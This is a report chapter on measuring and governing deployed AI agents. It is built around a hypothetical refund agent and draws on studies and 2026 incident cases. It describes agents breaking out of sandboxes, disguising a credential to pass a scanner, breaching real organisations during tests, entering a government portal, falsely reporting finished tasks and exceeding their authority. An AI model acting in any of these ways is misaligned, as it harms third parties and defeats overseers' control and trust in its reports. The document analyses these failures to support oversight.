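The largest body of data comes from a developer, Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) combines records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls by agents that customers built on its models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end, but it sees only individual tool calls from its customers' agents. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records themselves, so they had Claude classify them.

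The study measured Claude Code's work in *turns*. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | Start of the comparison | End of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
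| Duration that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

The growth in the longest turns is weak evidence about ordinary use. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Because the growth was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic infers that users' trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed to it. Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Even if that is true, it doesn't justify wider limits on its own. ExxonMobil, for example, gave its data-repair system less autonomy than the system's capability would have allowed because of the harm an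 unsupervised repair could do.

Among the sampled tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Nearly half of the calls concerned software engineering and only a few per cent concerned customer service, so the retailer can't assume that these figures apply to its refund desk.

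### More selective supervision, or weaker

Anthropic argues that users don't supervise agents less as they gain experience, but do it differently. New users approve each action and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. The increase in interruptions supports this interpretation, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

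But people also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting a mistake. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance. The published comparison doesn't show whether people interrupt more in sessions where they have turned approval off.

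The case for weaker supervision starts with *approval fatigue*, in which people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove inattention, because most requests may be harmless. At the refund desk, the agent proposes about four wrongful payments among every 100 large refunds. A careful employee who catches three will approve 97 payments, while one who reads nothing will approve all 100. The retailer could hardly tell the two employees apart by their approval rates, so it needs planted mistakes.

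Independent surveys provide better evidence of inattention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one kind of action, such as running destructive commands or opening sensitive files, without close review. The rate was 61% among those who carefully check the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve requests with less scrutiny, and the survey found no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards. Only 20% of respondents recorded or audited their agents' actions.

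Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many requests they approve.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. About a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. This is a problem for any system that gives an agent more authority when people repeatedly approve its work.

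Most people in both surveys also said they watch the agent and step in (57% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' sample and 69% of the respondents in Salerno and colleagues'). The two readings are therefore compatible, since people may watch whether the work is going in the right direction while paying little attention to individual permissions. The reasons developers gave Wu and colleagues for intervening fit this explanation. The most common was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and only 34% said they had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. Both surveys rely on self-reports from samples that don't represent all developers, and neither measured how many dangerous actions got through.

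Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence on fatigue supports doubts about universal approval, but it doesn't show that watching and interrupting agents catches more mistakes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer approvals. Programmers can test code before using it and often restore the old version, but at the refund desk, it is too late to interrupt the agent once the bank has accepted a payment.

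### A change of reviewers that hid an improvement

The people who grade an agent's work can distort the record of it as much as the people who supervise the agent. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1, at a rate of roughly 32,000 to 91,000 a week. Between late March and late August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. Their checklist covered nine areas, such as conversation structure, delays and whether the sound matched the picture, and the researchers averaged the nine scores into an overall score.

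Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and took about half of each batch, while reviewer C helped with only one. This overlap allowed Zhang and Esposito to separate the agent's performance from the reviewers' strictness, using the model

score = θ_t + γ_r + ε

Here θ_t is the agent's reliability in batch t, γ_r is how generous or strict reviewer r is, and ε is whatever else affects a single score. They estimated the model in two stages:

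1. They compared reviewers within the same batch to estimate γ_r, then removed it to get a score for each batch on reviewer A's scale.
2. They smoothed these scores over time, giving more weight to the more precise ones and estimating from the data how far reliability tends to move in a week.

Reviewer B scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A. The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

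As a result, the unadjusted scores were almost flat, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the adjusted scores rose by 0.102. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48. By 10 August, reviewer B was scoring 43% of the batch, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 and offset most of the gain. Over the whole period, the smoothed score rose by 0.53. Reviewer A's scores, which need no adjustment, rose at a similar rate of 0.124 a month.

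The retailer could make the same mistake with its refund audits. Suppose one auditor finds errors in 4% of large refunds. The agent then improves, so that she would find errors in only 3%, but a stricter colleague takes on half of the audits. He would find errors in 6% of the same refunds. The reported rate rises to 4.5%, and the retailer tightens the agent's limits even though the agent has improved. To prevent this, the retailer should keep at least one auditor throughout and have both auditors check refunds from the same week.

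A single correction for general strictness would not be enough, because reviewer B was much harsher than reviewer A about delays, barely harsher about conversation structure, and more lenient about *critical failures*, such as lost data or a dropped session. Critical failures became more common around the release of 12 April, while the overall score improved. They rose from 2.8% of interviews to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% in August. A faulty recording system may have caused some of the apparent failures, but a deployer watching only the overall score would have had no reason to investigate.

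The checklist could miss a problem. In a version the firm was testing before release, the reviewers' general impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the nine checklist scores barely changed. An open question such as "was anything wrong with this decision?" would let the retailer's auditors report problems missing from the form.

The adjustment assumes that the gap between reviewers is constant, but the gap varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. It can't detect a change in standards that both reviewers share. It also assumes that interviews are similar in every batch, but the share for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% during the spring, and the firm later began to recruit more candidates through advertising and search. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from a change in the candidates.

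### Movement that the change log missed

micro1 released three changes to the working agent that could have affected its behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The largest single shift in the adjusted score, a rise of 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the nearest earlier release. Zhang and Esposito can't tell whether someone changed a setting outside the recorded software, the supplier updated a model without renaming it, or different candidates were taking part. A re-evaluation trigger tied only to recorded releases would have missed the shift, whatever its cause.

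They also estimated how soon an evaluation goes out of date. If q is the variance of a week's unexplained movement, P is the uncertainty (also a variance) just after the last evaluation, and D is the smallest change that matters to the firm, the evaluation stops being able to rule out such a change after about

(D² − P)/q weeks

For a change as large as the one around the April release, 0.20 standard deviations, this gives about five weeks, with a plausible range of one to 21 weeks. The estimate depends heavily on the jump in late May. Without it, the remaining data are consistent with no unexplained movement. The retailer shouldn't copy the five-week figure, but it should repeat its tests on a schedule as well as after every known change.

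### Support tickets as a separate check

Reviewers' scores could improve while customers fared no better, so Zhang and Esposito compared the scores with support tickets. From 5 May to 17 September, candidates filed an average of 46 interview-related tickets a day and 312 about other technical problems. Interview-related tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to the other tickets, and by about 7% a month relative to the estimated number of interviews. The absolute number of interview-related tickets did not fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled.

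The agreement is useful because the tickets didn't pass through the reviewers or the checklist. It supports the direction of the change but not its size, because many people never complain and the new candidates may have complained more or less readily than the old ones. The retailer would have a more basic problem, because customers have a reason to complain when the agent wrongly refuses them but not when it wrongly pays them. Falling complaints might therefore mean that the agent had become too generous. Tickets would be a good check on wrongful refusals, but the retailer would still need audits to find wrongful payments.

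The study doesn't show that the evaluation programme caused the improvement. Findings arrived every fortnight, but the firm changed the working agent only three times, and the change log contains no reference to a finding. All the interviews used the same evaluated agent, so the study can't establish how it would have developed without the programme.

### Two weeks of attempts to break agents

Reviewers and complaints mostly reveal what happens when people use an agent as intended, whereas *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people try to misuse one. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers experimented with agents built on two models and OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The agents ran on isolated machines and had their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and permission to run programs. They could also rewrite their long-term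 memories and their operating instructions.

The researchers describe eleven cases of failure, which fall into several broad classes:

- *Confusion about authority.* Agents carried out requests from people who had no right to give them instructions, and some accepted false identities.
- *Disclosure.* One agent refused to reveal an identity number when asked directly, but handed over the whole email that contained it.
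- *Damage and waste.* Agents disabled useful software, started processes with no end and used up storage.
- *Spread between agents.* One agent passed unsafe practices on to another.
- *False reports.* Agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

In one case, a stranger asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox, and the owner could no longer use the agent's email. A deployer who relied on the agent's report would have wrongly recorded the secret as deleted. The retailer should therefore count refunds using the payment service's records, not the agent's summaries.

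Other attacks failed. One agent refused to spread hidden instructions to other agents. It also rejected more than 14 variations of a trick that used fake administrator tags and role-play to seek restricted technical information. Two agents correctly resisted an impostor who claimed that their owner's accounts had been stolen, but they checked the claim by sending a question to an account that was supposedly stolen. A real thief could have passed that check.

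The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues state that they were not trying to estimate failure rates. They report at least ten significant security breaches, but ten breaches in 50 attempts would mean something very different from ten in 5,000, and the researchers chose which weaknesses to pursue. The agents were also early prototypes with far wider permissions than a refund agent needs. The retailer's restricted account would block much of the damage, but it wouldn't fix the confusion about authority, which matters at a refund desk because all the customers sending the agent requests are strangers.

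One harmless episode shows why a safety case should cover agents' memory and communication. Two agents received similar requests from the same researcher to move files, and one complied while the other refused. After they discussed the requests on Discord, the first agreed to stop complying with them. This made it more cautious, but a mistaken warning could spread in the same way, changing an agent's behavior without any change to the model or software version.

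### Measuring what surrounds the model

A continuing safety case therefore needs safety performance indicators for the supervisors, the raters, the tasks and the agent's memory. Otherwise the retailer could misread its figures. If employees used to reject three of every 100 large refunds and now reject six, the agent may have become worse, the employees may have become stricter, or the cases may have become harder. The retailer can find out which by holding one of these constant at a time.

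| What may have changed | Measurement | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | The share of planted mistakes that employees catch | If the planted mistakes are equally hard each month, a change comes from the employees |
| Raters | Error rates that two auditors find in random samples from the same week | A persistent gap comes from the auditors, not the agent |
| Mix of tasks | The share of cases by size, product and language, with a separate error rate for each | If only the shares have changed, the agent may be no worse |
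| Memory | Decisions on a fixed set of old cases, with the agent's current memory and with an empty one | A difference that persists over repeated runs comes from the memory |

The refund agent's safety case assumes that the harness clears the agent's memory between cases, so the last comparison should show no difference. If there is a difference, the assumption is false and the privacy claim needs review too. The daily run of old cases to check for unannounced model changes should start with an empty memory each time, so that memory can't cause a difference.

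### Limits of observational evidence

Experienced users are a selected group, because people who dislike a tool tend to leave. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve actions automatically and the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of users who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic's published comparison of users by experience doesn't rule out this explanation for part of the increase it reports.

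Usage records, like the retailer's trial record, also leave out failures that nobody noticed or reported. A user may not notice that an agent read the wrong file, or may fix its mistake without telling anyone.

The developer also controls much of the evidence. Anthropic decided what to measure and publish, and used its own model for classification. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the original records. Anthropic can't always tell whether a risky action was real or part of a security test. A deployer can reduce this dependence by keeping its own logs and letting an independent auditor sample them.

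The hardest limit to overcome is the lack of a comparison group. Anthropic's staff intervened less often as the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, but better models, better software and more experience could all have contributed. Zhang and Esposito suggest that a firm vary how intensively it evaluates its agent over time and record which finding prompted each repair. They point out that introducing evaluation for one group of users at a time wouldn't work, because a repair to a shared agent reaches everyone at once.

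Supervision is easier to study this way, because the retailer can supervise two cases differently on the same day. It could start with small refunds, which the agent already pays without approval. For a month, employees would have to approve each payment before it was made in a randomly chosen half of these cases. In the other half, payments would wait ten minutes while the same employees watched the queue and could stop any of them. The retailer would plant 100 known mistakes in each half, set up so that none could pay out real money. If employees caught 75 under one method and 50 under the other, the difference would probably not be due to chance, and the retailer would know which method worked better in its own shop.

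## Cases in which access was exceeded, withdrawn or restored

The retailer can plant mistakes to learn which kind of supervision catches more errors, but the evidence on how an organisation should respond to a serious, unplanned failure comes from case reports. In 2026, AI developers, governments and journalists described several cases in which an agent exceeded its limits or a developer withdrew or withheld access. In most of these cases, the developer was also the deployer, because the agent was working inside the company or taking part in a test.

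### A long-running model that OpenAI suspended and readmitted

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. The model then did things that the company's existing tests had not captured.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to report its results only on an internal channel, but the rules of the public contest it was working on called for publication. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a scanner blocked a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and wrote openly that it did so to get past the scanner.

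OpenAI concludes that checking each action separately is not enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. Similarly, if the payment service rejects a 300-dollar refund, the refund agent could request two refunds of 150 dollars for the same order. Each is below the 200-dollar cap, and an employee who sees them an hour apart might approve both. The retailer can prevent this by applying the cap to the total refunded per order instead of to each payment.

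OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and made four changes. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to keep following its instructions through long sessions, added a monitor that examines the whole session and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model had done. After a pause, the user decides whether the work continues. Because the user wants the task finished, a deployer might prefer to have someone else decide.

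OpenAI recreated a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. This replay was the main evidence for readmission. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

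The replay is relevant because it uses failures that happened in practice, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI does not report the number of environments or the share of actions caught, and it names no outside reviewer. Even if the replay had contained 20 independent serious failures and the safeguards had caught them all, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 14%, by the formula used earlier for clean records. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some runs may have contained nothing to catch. Because OpenAI developed the safeguards in response to these failures, the replay is weaker evidence about how they would handle new kinds of failure.

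OpenAI's severity judgements also deserve scrutiny. Among the misses it considered minor, the model tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. It also issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop, but the command timed out. A deployer that grades a miss only by its outcome will treat such attempts as harmless. If the refund agent tries to pay one customer 100 times while the bank's connection is down, the retailer should still suspend the agent, even though no money was lost.

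OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. Most of the other evidence does not link evaluation to fewer failures in this way. But OpenAI gives no figures to support the claim, and it changed the model's training, monitoring and user controls during the same period.

### Tests that reached real organisations

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

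The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment.

In four of the runs, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the remaining run, an internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it searched the internet for others and broke into a company's application.

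The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded again that it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic finds this pattern encouraging but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than a failure of the models' alignment. That reasonably describes the open connection, but it fits less well where Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real. The distinction matters little for containment, since blocking the connection would have stopped the attacks in all six runs.

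An organisation that puts an agent into a test environment is already letting it act, so the test needs its own admission decision and operating limits. These tests needed especially firm limits because the models ran without the usual misuse filters and monitoring. Anthropic had left those out to measure what the models could do, and it says that doing so is safe only if the environment is properly contained. Nobody had adequately checked the stated assumption that there was no internet access.

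The retailer could make the same mistake in its imitation shop. If the test email account is live, an invented customer's address may belong to a real person, who would then receive messages about someone else's order. Before the first test, an engineer should try from inside the sandbox to send an email, contact the bank and open an outside website, and confirm that all three attempts fail. The retailer also needs someone to watch the logs during the tests and stop the testing if the agent reaches anything real. Anthropic lists checking every internet connection and monitoring tests live among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

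Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The earliest incidents dated from April. By 30 July it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that Anthropic temporarily halted training, strengthened security and made organisational changes. Anthropic was also arranging a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

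The evidence about a similar case at Google is much weaker. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news article about a different incident, mentions that Google's Gemini reached the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April. It also doesn't explain the cause or Google's response.

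### The Medicare portal and the late warning

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got round the blocks on an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public files. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The portal had nothing to do with any test.

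The direct harm appears to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no evidence that patient records were accessed. The information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses documents tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct much of the sequence of events, in which the warning took far longer than the breach.

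| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, reads the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
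| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The government announces it |

OpenAI notified the government 84 days after its agent got into a Medicare portal. It took up to 55 days to record the incident and then waited at least another 29. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, but the second came after OpenAI knew about the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that cites the company's account, OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed report. It later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

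Waiting for a full report reduces the risk of a mistaken warning, but it leaves the affected organisation unable to protect itself. For those 29 days, Services Australia did not know about a weakness that someone else could have exploited. The agency's own handling added further delay, and its systems had not detected the breach in June. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also look into the failure to detect the breach.

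Services Australia had no part in any safety case for this agent. It had not deployed the agent, set its limits or seen its test results, and it could not suspend the agent. If a safety case provides for alerting only the deployer's staff, an outsider in this position would not be informed.

The retailer's safety case should therefore list the outsiders its agent could affect, such as the bank, couriers and suppliers, and a contact at each who will respond. The deadline for warning them should run from the first credible evidence of harm, not from the end of the investigation. A first notice need only identify the affected system, when the agent reached it, what the agent appears to have done, and whom to call. The retailer also needs a way to receive such warnings, because another company's agent may find a weakness in the retailer's website.

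OpenAI has since apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one on reporting AI incidents within a set time. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government released the review's recommendations but not its findings. Outsiders therefore can't see how it explained the delays.

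### A release that failed the scope tests

Tests led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. The company had planned to release the model in October, but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and, in some, did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on reporting its work.

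The same model had become better at finishing tasks, so a test that counted only completed tasks might have favoured release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes how hard it is to train an agent to keep going when it meets obstacles without also teaching it to exceed its permissions.

A deployer can test whether an agent will exceed its access by giving it tasks that it cannot complete within its limits. A retailer whose agent may refund up to 200 dollars could prepare 100 cases in which the correct refund is higher and count how often the agent stops and passes the case to staff. It should then compare the agent's report of each case with the payment service's log. An agent that attempts a forbidden payment and reports it honestly needs firm external limits. If an agent conceals the attempt, the retailer also can't rely on its reports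 to find other failures.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the slides, documents and spreadsheets the model produces follow users' directions more closely. That is not evidence that the model stays within its authority when a task requires more access than it has. A deployer would need results for both versions on the same scope tests to judge whether the problem is solved.

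That autumn OpenAI also paused internal training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. By mid-November the company had resumed training, with the models' internet access cut off.

According to Jain, OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That bar would not have protected Services Australia, because the agent that entered the portal was never publicly released. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of internal development and testing also grow as models become more capable.

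### Triggers, delays and grounds for a return

The cases differ in how the problem came to light and in what had to change before access resumed.

| Case | What triggered action | Time taken | What changed | Grounds for restoring access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Failures seen in monitored internal use | No dates given for the suspension | OpenAI suspended internal access | A replay of past failures with new safeguards |
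| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Another developer's disclosure | About three months from the earliest incidents to discovery; suspension on the first day of the review | Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations | Stronger security reported, but no test results |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's review of past runs | Up to 55 days to discovery, then at least 29 to notification | Services Australia began repairing and hardening the portal | None applies, because the agency had never admitted the agent |
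| GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests before release | Stopped before the planned October release | OpenAI withheld the public release | No return; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead |
| OpenAI's most capable models | An agent's passage through a gap in network restrictions | Training resumed by mid-November | OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use | No internet access during training |

Anthropic acted within a day once it looked in the right place, but the earliest incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. In the Medicare case, too, most of the delay came before OpenAI recorded the incident. Approving a suspension faster would have done little to shorten either delay.

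If the retailer reviewed the agent's logs every 30 days, a fault that began at a random time would last 15 days on average before the next review, and the agent would handle 7,500 cases in that time. Weekly reviews would reduce this to 1,750 cases. Both figures assume that the review finds the fault, so the retailer should search the logs for specific signs of faults as well as read a sample of cases.

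One such sign is another attempt after a refusal. In both of the long-running model's failures described above and at the Medicare portal, the agent met a barrier and found a way round it. The retailer could have the payment service alert an employee whenever the agent changes the amount, account or order number after a rejected refund. Some alerts would come from harmless corrections of typing errors, but the employee could check them before the agent found another way to issue the refund.

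None of the reported decisions to restore access used a published threshold set before the failure. The replay is the closest to a readmission test, but OpenAI decided afterwards which misses were minor. A deployer can avoid this by writing the conditions for restoring access into its safety case when it first admits the agent.

### Rates, unreported cases and other possible procedures

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, but this is not the rate at which Claude attacks real organisations. Anthropic reviewed runs in which the model could have obtained internet access, and doesn't report how many had a working connection. If only 600 did, the rate among those would be 1%. The models had also been told to break into something, unlike a refund agent.

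We also cannot tell from the published cases how many others there are. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and learned of them only because the developers searched their records. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that in November the companies could still choose whether to disclose such incidents. A developer that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that never looks, so the retailer should not choose a supplier by counting its published failures.

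It is also hard to know whether another procedure would have prevented the harm. The answer is clearest for Anthropic's tests, because all six runs depended on an internet connection that a technical check could have found. Earlier notice to Australia would not have prevented the access in June, but it would have let the agency repair the portal sooner.

OpenAI concludes from its experience with the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so some failures will appear only in limited use. That is probably true in general, but these particular failures may have been foreseeable. The model took an hour to get out of its sandbox, and an hour-long test before internal use might have exposed the same persistence.

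Nobody can observe the harm that the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra may have avoided. A deployer that rejects an agent can still gather some evidence by keeping it in shadow mode. If the agent repeatedly proposed refunds beyond its authority over the next month, the retailer would have better grounds for rejecting it. If it did not, the retailer could repeat the scope tests before deciding whether to admit the agent on trial.

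## What rules, developers' commitments and older industries require

So far, the retailer has made every decision about its refund agent itself. But its customers, its bank and other companies bear part of the risk, so governments and regulators have reason to take part in those decisions. For any rule they make, a deployer needs to know who admits the agent, what evidence that decision requires, what reopens it and who can withdraw permission. The most detailed government guidance written for agents is voluntary, while the binding laws mostly cover particular uses or the largest developers.

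### Singapore's guidance for deployers

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Version 1.5 followed in May. The digital ministry's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for organisations deploying agents they have built or bought. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

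Under this framework, the deployer makes the admission decision. It starts by estimating how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Access to sensitive data, permission to change records and irreversible actions make failures worse. Failures are more likely when the agent has greater autonomy, handles complicated tasks, is exposed to untrusted content or is a purchased product that the deployer can't inspect. IMDA adds that ordinary software suits some jobs better. If the retailer refunds every unopened return within 30 days, a fixed rule can pay those refunds without an agent.

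The evidence should come from tests of the whole workflow, including the agent's choice of tools and its requests for approval. One of the framework's cases shows how to test a privacy limit. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, examined an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited, using seven user accounts and four areas of the business. The testers logged in as employees with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about data outside their area, such as a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those that authorised users received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. The retailer could log in as one customer and try to get another customer's address in the same way.

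Dayos, which sells automation software, turned a risk assessment into limits. It scored each type of request to its IT help desk on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
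| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

Dayos treats the first group as fully reversible, which is doubtful. If it grants an intruder access by mistake, it can cancel the access, but the intruder still knows what he has read. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help if the user is the intruder. Dayos reports that it retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves 121,000 dollars a year in licence fees. It gives no error rate, so the case is evidence that a company can work with such tiers, but not that they reduce harm.

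The framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, though elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The retailer's plan, in which an employee approves only large refunds, fits the second description. IMDA also recommends that the system refuse an action by default if no approver can be reached. Under that default, the retailer would hold large refunds over a weekend if no employee was available to approve them.

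Four kinds of change should reopen the decision: technical changes such as a new model, changes in the business or its surroundings, worsening performance, and new legal requirements. IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. Sorting changes by type can miss important ones, because even a one-line change to the prompt can alter the agent's decisions. The retailer could run its fixed set of old cases after every prompt change and move to a full review if the decisions shift.

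Because the framework creates no permit, there is nothing for a regulator to withdraw. Only the deployer can suspend the agent under it.

### The European Union's binding rules

The EU's AI Act is law, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed its main duties for *high-risk* systems. According to the National Law Review, these duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, from 2 August 2028.

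A stand-alone system is high-risk if its purpose falls within an area the Act lists, such as employment, education, essential services or law enforcement. Paying refunds for clothing does not obviously fall within any of them. If the retailer serves EU customers with an agent it built and launched after 2 August 2026, it must still ensure that the agent makes clear to them that they are dealing with AI.

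If the retailer also built an agent to sift job applications for its customer-service team, that agent would be high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a company creating an agent for a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a *provider*, the Act's term for the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. The retailer would have to assess the agent against the Act's requirements before using it, or have an approved outside body do so. It would then declare that the agent conforms and register it in an EU database.

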